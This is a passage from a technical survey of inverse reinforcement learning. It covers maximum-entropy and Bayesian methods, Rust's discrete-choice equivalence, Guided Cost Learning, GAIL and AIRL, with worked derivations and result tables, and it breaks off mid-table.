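where $\alpha(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The second line is a conservation law: the agent's visits to a state must equal its starts there plus its discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Every $x$ that obeys the law belongs to some policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_b x(s,b)$. The search therefore runs over all policies at once, and no candidate reward ever appears.

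Syed and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to two orders of magnitude for LPAL over MWAL, not over Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The speed-up depends heavily on the problem. The table shows how many seconds each method took to find a policy whose value was at least 95 per cent of the demonstrator's.

| Grid | Features | MWAL with value iteration | MWAL with policy iteration | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
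| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61 | 35 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 11 |
| 128 × 128 | 64 | 406 | 308 | 80 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 589 |

The speedup of more than a hundred times comes from a small grid with a separate feature for every cell. On the 128 by 128 grid with 64 features, the size that Abbeel and Ng used, LPAL was about four to five times as fast, and on the largest grid it was only about three times as fast. Its advantage grows as features are added and shrinks as the number of states increases.

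LPAL also did worse than MWAL when the demonstrator was far from optimal. Syed and colleagues used a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They built three demonstrators, each perfect on one feature and mediocre on the other two, and scored the learned policies on randomly chosen weights. The fast but careless driver averaged 8.25, while the policies learned from it averaged 9.83 with MWAL and 8.84 with LPAL. The order was the same for the other two demonstrators. LPAL scored lower because its linear program had many optimal solutions. No policy can beat a demonstrator on a feature where the demonstrator is already perfect, so the largest guaranteed advantage is zero. Any policy that at least equals the demonstrator on all three features is therefore optimal, and the solver may return any of them. Both methods still did better than the demonstrator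 because they assume in advance that speed, safety and staying on the road are all good.

LPAL outputs a policy but does not estimate the demonstrator's reward, so there is no reward to plan with if the dynamics change. It also requires known dynamics and must solve for one unknown per state-action pair. The 128 by 128 grid has about 65,000 unknowns, and adding two velocity components to the state raises that to more than a billion.

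## 2007 to 2010: treating mistakes as random noise

Abbeel and Ng could copy an inconsistent demonstrator by mixing policies, but a mixture does not explain the inconsistency. Ng and Russell's inequalities, which are meant to recover the reward itself, fail as soon as the demonstrator is inconsistent. In the three-cell corridor, one left turn from B by a demonstrator who otherwise always goes right rules out the true reward and almost every other reward. Because the demonstrator has gone both ways from B, left and right must be equally good there, so A and C have the same value. Going right from A must be at least as good as staying there, so B is worth at least as much as A. Staying in C must be at least as good as going back, so C is worth at least as much as B. All three cells therefore have the same value, and if the reward depends only on the cell, it must be the same in every cell.

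Real behaviour is much less consistent than this. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) cite earlier research in which only 35 per cent of 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. They also asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places under six conditions, such as rush hour or snow. No more than eight students chose the same route under any condition, and only six kept to one route under all of them.

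Some of this inconsistency may not be error. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that a person may know things the observer does not, or that their choices may be inherently somewhat random. Between 2007 and 2010, IRL researchers dealt with all these causes in the same way, by replacing the optimal demonstrator with one who chooses randomly but is more likely to pick better actions.

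### Two models of an imperfect demonstrator

The Boltzmann-rational model takes the optimal Q-values and turns them into probabilities:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*(s,b)}}.$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator chooses uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows their choices approach optimality. In the corridor with a reward of 1 in C, going right from B is worth 9 and going left is worth 7.29. A demonstrator with a $\beta$ of 1 goes left from B about 15 per cent of the time, and one with a $\beta$ of 2.7 does so about 1 per cent of the time. The stray step is therefore unlikely under the true reward, but no longer impossible.

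There is something odd about this demonstrator. $Q^*$ is the value of an action followed by perfect behaviour, so the demonstrator errs at every step while planning as though they will never err again. The soft-optimal model removes the mismatch. Its demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy $-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$ of the choice in each state, and their values include the same bonus in all later states:

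$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)-V_{\text{soft}}(s)},\qquad V_{\text{soft}}(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)},$$

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{\text{soft}}(s').$$

In the corridor, the two models nearly agree. With a $\beta$ of 1, the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator goes right from B 84.7 per cent of the time and the soft-optimal one 85.1 per cent. They differ more where some actions leave more options open than others. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of three equally good routes between two places. Routes 1 and 2 share their first stretch, while route 3 is separate from the start. A Boltzmann-rational driver splits evenly between the two equally good first moves, so route 3 gets 50 per cent of the trips and the other two get 25 per cent each. For the soft-optimal driver, the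 shared stretch is worth an extra $\log 2$ because it leads to two good routes. That driver takes it two times in three, and each route gets a third of the trips.

Ziebart and colleagues consider the uneven split a defect, because the Boltzmann-rational model can give equally rewarding routes different probabilities and can even make the best route less probable than a worse one. But the 50–25–25 split is more realistic than equal shares if drivers think of routes 1 and 2 as one route, as they may well do when the two differ only in which side of a small square they pass.

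### The maximum-entropy likelihood and its gradient

Abbeel and Ng had left open the problem that many different distributions over routes have the same feature expectations as the demonstrations. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip drives in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges. Ziebart and colleagues therefore chose the matching distribution with the highest entropy, which favours no route more than the features require.

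The formula follows in a few lines for an MDP in which each action has a single certain outcome. Let $\zeta$ be a path, $\phi(\zeta)$ the sum of the features along it, and $\mu_E$ the average of that sum over the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$ subject to $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\phi(\zeta)=\mu_E$ and $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)=1$. Give the feature constraints the multipliers $w$ and the last constraint the multiplier $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives

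$$-\log P(\zeta)-1+w\cdot\phi(\zeta)+\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\zeta\mid w)=\frac{e^{w\cdot\phi(\zeta)}}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\zeta'}e^{w\cdot\phi(\zeta')}.$$

The multipliers are now the reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a path $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable.

To find the weights, the algorithm maximises the average log-likelihood of the demonstrated paths, which is $L(w)=w\cdot\mu_E-\log Z(w)$. The derivative of $\log Z$ is $\sum_\zeta \phi(\zeta)e^{w\cdot\phi(\zeta)}/Z(w)$, the average of the features under the model's own distribution. The gradient is therefore

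$$\nabla L(w)=\mu_E-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid w)\,\phi(\zeta),$$

or demonstrated minus predicted feature expectations. If the model's drivers use the interstate less than the real ones do, its weight goes up. At the maximum the two sides are equal, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to a learner that follows the fitted random policy. The log-likelihood also has no false peaks, so simple gradient steps suffice. The Boltzmann-rational likelihood lacks this property, and an algorithm that maximises it can get stuck.

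Suppose drivers choose between two routes that differ only in that one has an extra unit of some feature, such as a mile of riverside road, and 80 per cent take the route with the extra unit. The model's probability for this route is $e^w/(1+e^w)$, where $w$ is the feature's weight. At a weight of 0, the prediction is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. At a weight of 1, the prediction is 0.73 and the gradient has fallen to 0.07. The gradient reaches zero when $e^w/(1+e^w)=0.8$, which gives $w=\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If drivers were assumed always to choose optimally, the weight would have to be 0, because they use both routes.

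If 99 per cent of drivers took the riverside route, the weight would be $\ln 99$, about 4.6. These drivers may like the river more, or they may choose more carefully. We cannot tell which from their choices, because the choices depend only on the product of the reward's scale and the rationality parameter. Researchers usually fix the parameter at 1 by convention, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does. If every driver took the riverside route, the likelihood would keep rising as the weight grew, so there would be no finite estimate without a penalty on large weights.

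### Solving the forward problem at every step

The first term of the gradient comes straight from the data, and the algorithm computes it once. The second is an average over every path the model's demonstrator might take, and it changes whenever $w$ changes. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so listing them is hopeless. Ziebart and colleagues used a method with two passes instead:

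1. In the backward pass, start from the destination and compute for each state $s$ the total weight $Z_s$ of all paths from there. Each $Z_s$ is a sum over actions of $e^{\text{reward}}$ times the total weight of the next state.
2. Divide each action's share of $Z_s$ by $Z_s$ to get its probability.
3. In the forward pass, start from the origin and use these probabilities to compute how often the demonstrator is expected to visit each state.
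4. Multiply the expected visits by the features and add them up.

Taking logarithms in the first step shows that $\log Z_s$ is the soft value $V_{\text{soft}}(s)$. The backward pass is value iteration with the logarithm of a sum in place of the maximum, so it solves the forward problem for the current weights. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore write the algorithm as a loop that runs soft value iteration and then takes one gradient step.

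Softening the maximum does not reduce the computation needed for planning. Kang proves that a soft sweep, like an ordinary one, multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. On Abbeel and Ng's 128 by 128 grid, the entropy bonus raises the largest possible value from 100 to about 239, so the bound on the number of sweeps rises from about 1,150 to about 1,230. A hundred gradient steps require solving the planning problem a hundred times, with a forward pass after each solution.

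### When actions have uncertain outcomes

The path formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. For other problems, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's weight by the probability of its chance events. They justified this approximation by assuming that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show that the approximation produces risk-seeking behaviour. In effect, the model treats chance outcomes as if the demonstrator could choose them. Suppose the choice is between a sure reward of 0 and a fair gamble between +3 and −3. The sure option has weight 1 and the gamble has weight $\tfrac12e^{3}+\tfrac12e^{-3}$, or about 10, so the modelled demonstrator gambles 91 per cent of the time, although both options have the same expected reward.

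Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by maximising only the entropy of the actions, each conditioned on what the demonstrator knows at the time. This gives the soft-optimal model in the form above, which averages over outcomes before exponentiating. Its demonstrator takes the gamble half the time. The gradient is still the demonstrated feature expectations minus the predicted ones.

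They tested the method on a simulated helicopter with five flights of 100 time steps each, generated by adding noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller. They compared it with maximum margin planning, a method from 2006 that looks for a reward under which the demonstrations beat all alternatives by a margin. That method did badly because no cost function gave an optimal flight the same features as the noisy ones. Under the true cost, the optimal controller for the cost learned by the new method did at least as well as the demonstrations. The test suited the new method, though, since the demonstrator's errors were random noise around the best action.

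### Twenty-five taxi drivers

The main test of maximum-entropy IRL on human behavior used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove more than 100,000 miles in more than 3,000 hours over about three months. Ziebart and colleagues represented the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and over 900,000 actions. Every trip had its own destination and therefore its own forward problem, but all trips shared one set of weights on 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and numbers of left turns. To save time, the researchers considered only a limited class of reasonably good paths for each trip.

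They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 using only each trip's origin and destination. The last column of the table shows the average logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the route the driver took.

| Model | Distance shared with real route | Routes at least 90% matched | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
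| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Boltzmann-rational, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann-rational, cheapest route for its weights | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model did best on every measure. Its lead over the Boltzmann-rational model was small on the first two, about one to three percentage points, and most of the improvement over predicting the fastest route came from learning the drivers' costs, which both models did. The difference in log probability means that the maximum-entropy model gave the real route nearly three times the probability that the Boltzmann-rational model did, on average.

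In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues added features for the time of day, the day of the week, traffic reports and each individual road segment, and trained on 80 per cent of the trips. The predicted routes then shared 82.6 per cent of their distance with the real ones, and 61 per cent of routes matched. When given the destination, the model predicted 93.2 per cent of 55,725 turns correctly, compared with 86.2 per cent for the best method based on how often drivers had made each turn before. When the model had to infer the destination from the first tenth of a trip, it missed by 6.7 kilometres on average, compared with 7.7 for an existing system that assumed drivers take efficient routes. Late in the trip, the two were about equally accurate.

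In these prediction tests on the same city's roads, random choice around a learned cost described taxi drivers better than strict pursuit of the fastest route did. Nobody could check whether the learned weights were right, because there was no independent measure of what the drivers wanted.

### Bayesian IRL

Maximum-entropy IRL returns a single set of weights, even when the demonstrations fit many others almost as well. A year earlier, Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed computing a probability for every possible reward. They combined a prior $P(R)$, which expresses what the observer believes about rewards before seeing any behaviour, with the Boltzmann-rational likelihood of the demonstrated actions $(s_i,a_i)$:

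$$P(R\mid\text{data})\ \propto\ P(R)\,\prod_i\frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s_i,a_i)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*_R(s_i,b)}}.$$

Suppose the observer of the corridor thinks the reward is equally likely to be in A or in C, and $\beta$ is 1. A step left from B is 5.5 times as probable if the reward is in A as it is if the reward is in C, so after one such step the odds are 5.5 to 1 in favour of A. One step right from B brings them back to even. After ninety-nine steps right and one left, the left step cancels one of the right steps, and the other ninety-eight are overwhelming evidence for C.

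The prior also gives the observer a basis for choosing among rewards that explain the behaviour equally well. A prior that favours rewards near zero suits problems where few states matter. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with one such prior, and a complete optimal policy as evidence, the most probable reward is the one Ng and Russell's method returns. The penalty $\lambda$ in the linear program is therefore equivalent to a prior belief about the reward. For a computer game in which an agent explores a dungeon, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior under which similar states tend to have similar rewards. This prior reduced the error in the learned reward compared with priors that treat every state separately.

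The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled from it with PolicyWalk, their version of Markov chain Monte Carlo. The method is a random walk that visits each reward in proportion to its probability.

1. Start from a random reward and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward, a small fixed step away.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed reward. If some action now beats the policy's choice, run policy iteration, starting from the current policy, to find the new optimal one.
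4. If the proposed reward is more probable than the current one, move to it. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay.
5. Repeat from step 2, and average the rewards visited.

The average reward over the posterior is enough for imitation. Because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, the policy that is optimal for the average reward has the highest expected value over the posterior.

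Step 3 takes the most computation. The likelihood contains $Q^*_R$, so the sampler needs the optimal Q-values for every reward it proposes, including the ones it rejects. Reusing the old policy shortens the work, because a small change in reward usually leaves the optimal policy the same or nearly the same, but each proposal still needs its own set of Q-values. If each set took a second to compute on the 128 by 128 grid, about as long as planning from scratch, 10,000 proposals would take nearly three hours, compared with half a minute for Abbeel and Ng's 30 rounds.

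Ramachandran and Amir proved that the number of steps the walk needs grows roughly with the square of the number of states, which is on the order of 268 million steps for the grid. The result depends on capping the rewards at a size that shrinks as states are added, so the demonstrations can never favour one reward over another by more than a fixed factor, however many states there are. The theorem therefore has little bearing on the case of most interest, in which the evidence is strong.

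In experiments on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, Bayesian IRL recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's method and led to better policies. The demonstrators were reinforcement learners stopped shortly before they reached an optimal policy, and planners that looked slightly too few steps ahead. Neither made exactly the errors that the Boltzmann-rational model describes, so the method tolerated some misspecification. Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers had still demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple environments, and most work on faster sampling dates from around then or later.

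### Hidden reasons or random choices

Rust had derived the same soft-optimal probabilities for Harold Zurcher's bus engines two decades earlier, starting from the opposite assumption, that Zurcher never made a mistake. In Rust's model, Zurcher always took the action with the largest sum of $Q(s,a)$ and an unseen shock.

Kang sets out the proof that the two models coincide. A shock from Rust's distribution, shifted so that its average is zero, falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-(x+c)})$, where $c$ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The largest total falls below $x$ only if all of them do, and since the shocks are independent, the probabilities multiply:

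$$\prod_a \exp\!\bigl(-e^{-(x+c-Q(s,a))}\bigr)=\exp\!\Bigl(-e^{-(x+c)}\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Bigr).$$

This is the same distribution shifted up by $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, which is therefore the average value of the best option. A similar calculation shows that action $a$ is the best option with probability $e^{Q(s,a)}/\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$.

A second demonstrator sees no shocks and chooses probabilities $q_a$ to maximise $\sum_a q_aQ(s,a)-\sum_a q_a\log q_a$, the expected value plus the entropy bonus. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives $q_a=e^{Q(s,a)}/\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$, and the maximum is again $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. Both demonstrators therefore value future states by the same formula, so their Q-values satisfy the same equation. That equation has only one solution, so the two demonstrators behave identically.

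In Rust's model, the entropy bonus equals the average shock to the action taken, as Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the earlier example of a 5 per cent replacement rate, the average shock is 3.0 for replacing and 0.05 for keeping. Weighted by how often each happens, these come to 0.2, which is the entropy of a choice with probabilities of 5 and 95 per cent. Rawat and Rust find this interpretation more natural, since they see no clear reason why a person would value randomness for its own sake.

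The equivalence does not extend to the Boltzmann-rational model, which uses $Q^*$ and so leaves later shocks out of its values. Choice data also cannot show which reading of the soft-optimal model is right, although the difference matters to anyone who acts on the result. A planner with the learned reward should avoid repeating an early engine replacement if it was a random lapse. But if the engine was replaced because a driver reported that it was running rough, the planner would do better to obtain the report.

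### What the noise has to look like

Under the Boltzmann-rational model, an action that is worse than the best one by $d$ is $e^{-\beta d}$ times as probable. With a $\beta$ of 1, an action that is 1 unit worse is 37 per cent as likely as the best action, and one that is 5 units worse is less than 1 per cent as likely. The soft-optimal model uses the same rule but measures the loss in soft values. Both models therefore assume that the best action is the most likely and that worse mistakes are rarer. They also assume that the same $\beta$ applies everywhere, so they cannot represent a driver who is careful at junctions and careless on the motorway.

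In both models, the best action is always the most probable one. If someone who wants to reach C goes left from B on 60 per cent of their visits because they reliably confuse the two directions, no positive $\beta$ makes their behaviour consistent with a reward in C alone. Under both models, the habit counts as evidence of a preference for A, and further demonstrations of the same kind only add to that evidence.

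## 2016 to 2018: neural network rewards and partly solved inner problems

Ziebart and colleagues could solve the forward problem exactly because Pittsburgh's road network is a finite list of segments with known connections. A robot arm's state is continuous. With seven joints, it includes seven angles and seven velocities, and dividing each into only ten levels gives 100 trillion states. The dynamics are also usually unknown. For example, nobody has a reliable formula for how a plate moves when it touches a dish rack. Without the dynamics, a program can't evaluate the Bellman equation's sum over next states, so it has to use reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error and can need millions of steps for one reward function.

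Researchers also wanted to stop designing features by hand. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) mentions an earlier table tennis project whose features included the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow. A neural network can instead compute a reward directly from the raw state. Others had already fitted network rewards using exact planning, on small artificial problems that value iteration could solve. But fitting a network takes many small gradient steps, and the maximum-entropy likelihood can have local maxima once the reward is no longer a weighted sum of features. Running reinforcement learning to completion on a robot for every gradient step would be impractical.

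From 2016, several groups therefore stopped solving the forward problem to completion. They improved the policy a little, adjusted the reward a little, and repeated.

### Guided Cost Learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel kept the maximum-entropy model, in which a path $\zeta$ has probability $e^{r(\zeta)}/Z$. (They wrote it with costs, which are negative rewards.) The difficult part is the normalising term $Z$, the total of $e^{r(\zeta)}$ over all possible paths. Their method estimates it by importance sampling, using $M$ paths drawn from a policy that gives path $\zeta$ the probability $q(\zeta)$:

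$$Z\approx\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{e^{r(\zeta_j)}}{q(\zeta_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for the fact that the policy produces some paths more often than others. The estimate is right on average for any policy that can produce every path, but it may be very unreliable. Suppose 999 paths have a reward of 0 and one has a reward of 7. The true $Z$ is $999+e^7$, or about 2,096. If the policy picks paths uniformly, 100 samples will miss the high-reward path about 90 per cent of the time, and the estimate will then be 1,000. If the policy instead picks each path in proportion to $e^{r}$, every sample gives the true $Z$.

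The ideal sampling policy is therefore the solution of the forward problem for the current reward. Guided Cost Learning moves towards it in small steps:

1. Run the current policy a few times on the robot and add the paths to the stock of samples.
2. Adjust the reward network to make the demonstrations more probable, using the whole stock to estimate $Z$.
3. Fit a simple linear model of the dynamics around the latest paths, and use it to improve the policy slightly under the new reward.
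4. Return to step 1.

The reward update in step 2 follows the maximum-entropy gradient, with a weighted average over samples in place of the exact prediction:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta r_\theta(\zeta_i^{\text{demo}})-\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\nabla_\theta r_\theta(\zeta_j),\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{r_\theta(\zeta_j)}}{q(\zeta_j)}.$$

When the batches of samples were small, Finn and colleagues had to add the demonstrations to them. Otherwise training could keep raising the reward of the demonstrated paths without raising the estimate of $Z$, so the likelihood could grow without limit. They also penalised rewards that changed abruptly along a path or that failed to rise as a demonstration approached its goal. The second penalty relies on an assumption about the task that suits jobs such as putting an object in a particular place.

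The researchers tested Guided Cost Learning on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm by hand. The first task was to put a plate gently into a slot of a dish rack. A reward that the researchers wrote by hand made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. Guided Cost Learning succeeded every time after 90 sample runs, while relative entropy IRL, an earlier method that draws all its samples from one fixed distribution, never succeeded. The second task was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot located by camera. Guided Cost Learning succeeded in 84.7 per cent of attempts and the earlier method in 10 per cent. With a much simpler reward function in place of the neural network, both methods failed completely.

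The 84.7 per cent success rate is for policies learned together with the reward for each new position of the cup. When Finn and colleagues kept the learned reward fixed and trained a new policy on it, success fell to 34 per cent. On the dish task, the fixed reward did work for new positions. They attributed the failure on the cup task to the network's training samples, which came only from near the demonstrations and the current policy, so its values elsewhere were unreliable. For difficult tasks, they suggested keeping the policy and discarding the reward. This is reasonable for imitation, but it defeats the main purpose of learning a reward.

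### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone who only wants a policy should learn a reward at all. They showed that maximum-entropy IRL with an unrestricted reward is equivalent to a matching problem. Write $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ for the occupancy measure of the learner's policy and $\rho_E(s,a)$ for the demonstrator's. The problem is

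$$\max_\pi H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho_\pi(s,a)=\rho_E(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s,a,$$

where $H$ is the policy's discounted entropy. In Ziebart and colleagues' derivation, the reward weights were the multipliers of the feature constraints. Here there is one constraint for each state-action pair, and its multiplier is the reward of that pair. The nested loop of the older algorithms is therefore a case of what optimisers call dual ascent, which works well when the inner step is cheap. In IRL it is not.

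Exact matching is also the wrong goal when demonstrations are few. Four trajectories of 50 steps contain at most 200 state-action pairs, and a learner that matched them exactly could never do anything else. Ho and Ermon therefore replaced the constraints with a penalty, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are equal. A classifier can estimate it from samples. Their method, known as GAIL, looks for a policy $\pi$ and a classifier $D$ that solve

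$$\min_\pi\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi).$$

The discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator rather than the learner. (Ho and Ermon used the opposite labels.) The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images by training a generator against a classifier that separates the generator's images from real ones.

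In each round, the learner runs its policy and records what happens. The discriminator then takes one gradient step towards telling the two sets of data apart. Finally, with $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ as its reward, the policy takes one step of trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy can change at once.

For given policies, the best discriminator is $D=\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$. If a state-action pair makes up 30 per cent of the demonstrator's behaviour and 10 per cent of the learner's, $D$ is 0.75 and the learner's reward for that pair is about 1.39. If the learner overshoots and the percentages are reversed, $D$ falls to 0.25 and the reward falls to about 0.29. Once the two behaviours match everywhere, $D$ is 0.5 and the reward is about 0.69 for every pair.

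The final discriminator is useless as a reward because a new learner trained on it would earn the same reward whatever it did. An earlier discriminator also fails to describe what the demonstrator wants, because it assigns low reward to anything the learner currently does too often, no matter how much the demonstrator likes it. The weights in Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm had a similar defect.

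GAIL worked very well as an imitation method. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from policies they had trained on the true reward. The table compares some of GAIL's average scores with those of behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, and of a method that matches feature expectations as Abbeel and Ng did.

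| Task and number of trajectories | Behavioural cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant, 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher, 4 | −11.0 | – | −67.2 | −4.1 |

The humanoid's observations contain 376 numbers and its actions 17, far too many for a table of states. Reacher, a simple task of moving an arm to a target, was the exception. With four trajectories, GAIL's average score was below the random policy's −43.2, although its results varied enormously between runs. With 11 trajectories, it roughly matched behavioural cloning.

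### Getting a reward out of the discriminator

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that a discriminator need not lose the reward at the end. They proved that Guided Cost Learning is equivalent to adversarial training with a discriminator of the form

$$D(\zeta)=\frac{e^{r(\zeta)}/Z}{e^{r(\zeta)}/Z+q(\zeta)}.$$

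The program can compute the probability $q(\zeta)$ of each path under its own policy, so it can put $q(\zeta)$ into the formula and learn only $r$ and $Z$. When the policy matches the demonstrator, $D$ is still 0.5 everywhere, but the discriminator retains a reward $r$ for which $e^{r(\zeta)}/Z$ equals the demonstrator's distribution over paths.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this version and found that it learned badly. With 50 demonstrations it scored 461 on an ant task where GAIL scored 1,359, because a classifier of whole trajectories easily overfits. Their own method, adversarial IRL or AIRL, classifies single steps instead:

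$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The policy's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The average of $-\log\pi$ over the policy's own actions is its entropy, so the learner is solving the soft-optimal forward problem with $f$ as the reward.

If training reaches equilibrium, $D$ is 0.5 and $f(s,a)$ equals $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probability. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, this is the advantage $Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)-V_{\text{soft}}(s)$, the difference between the action's value and the state's value. Kang points out that Hotz and Miller's inversion already obtained this information from observed choice frequencies.

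The advantage, $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, explains the demonstrations perfectly but transfers very badly. If it is used as the reward in any environment with the same states and actions, the soft-optimal policy is $\pi_E$ again, whatever the dynamics. This is because, when all future soft values are zero, the soft value of each state is $\log\sum_a\pi_E(a\mid s)=\log 1=0$, so zero is the solution everywhere. In the earlier example of the corridor with rewired buttons, a learner with this reward still presses "right" in B 85 per cent of the time, as the demonstrator did, and heads for A.

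### Separating reward from shaping

To obtain a reward that transfers, Fu and colleagues gave $f$ the structure of potential-based shaping:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The network $g$ is meant to represent the reward, and $h$ is meant to represent the shaping. This requires $g$ to depend only on the state, because if it could also depend on the action, it could represent the whole advantage without $h$.

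Suppose the true reward also depends only on the state and each action has one certain outcome. The advantage is then $r(s)+\gamma V_{\text{soft}}(s')-V_{\text{soft}}(s)$. Setting this equal to $f$ and rearranging gives

$$\bigl[g(s)-r(s)\bigr]-\bigl[h(s)-V_{\text{soft}}(s)\bigr]=-\gamma\bigl[h(s')-V_{\text{soft}}(s')\bigr].$$

The left side depends only on the present state, so the right side must be the same for every state that can come next. In the corridor, A can lead to A or B, so the error $h-V_{\text{soft}}$ is the same in A and B. B can lead to A or C, so the error is also the same in A and C. The error is therefore constant throughout the corridor, and $g$ must equal the true reward plus another constant. The argument works whenever chains of shared predecessors link all the states, a condition that Fu and colleagues call decomposability.

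A ring of four rooms, A, B, C and D, does not meet this condition if the agent must move to a neighbouring room at every step. A and C lead only to B and D, which lead only back to A and C, so no chain links the two pairs. With a discount factor of 0.9, we can add 10 to the learned reward of A and C, subtract 9 from that of B and D, and add 10 to $h$ in A and C without changing $f$. If the agent later gains the ability to stay in a room, a planner with this reward may settle in A even if the demonstrator had no reason to.

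In lecture notes from June 2026, Kang finds that AIRL's guarantee needs four things: a reward that depends only on the state, deterministic transitions, linked states that the data cover, and an exact equilibrium. If any of these is missing, the shaping ambiguity can return. Random transitions cause another problem, because $h(s')$ depends on which next state the agent happens to reach, while the target $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ does not. As a result, $f$ may be unable to represent the correct answer, even with unlimited data.

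### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random MDPs with 16 states and four actions, in which the agent earned 1 for acting in one particular state. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. With a reward that could depend on the action, it recovered a shaped advantage. When they then changed the transition probabilities, planning with the state-only reward gave optimal behaviour, while planning with the action-dependent reward was only slightly better than acting at random.

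Two harder tests used continuous control. In one, an agent learned from demonstrations in a maze where the way to the goal went round the left side of a wall, and then had to reach the goal in a maze where only the right side was open. In the other, the demonstrator was a four-legged simulated "ant" running forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. Each IRL method supplied a reward for training a new policy in the changed environment. GAIL has no reward to offer, so its old policy had to serve. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives these mean scores over five runs:

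| What was carried over | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory method, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
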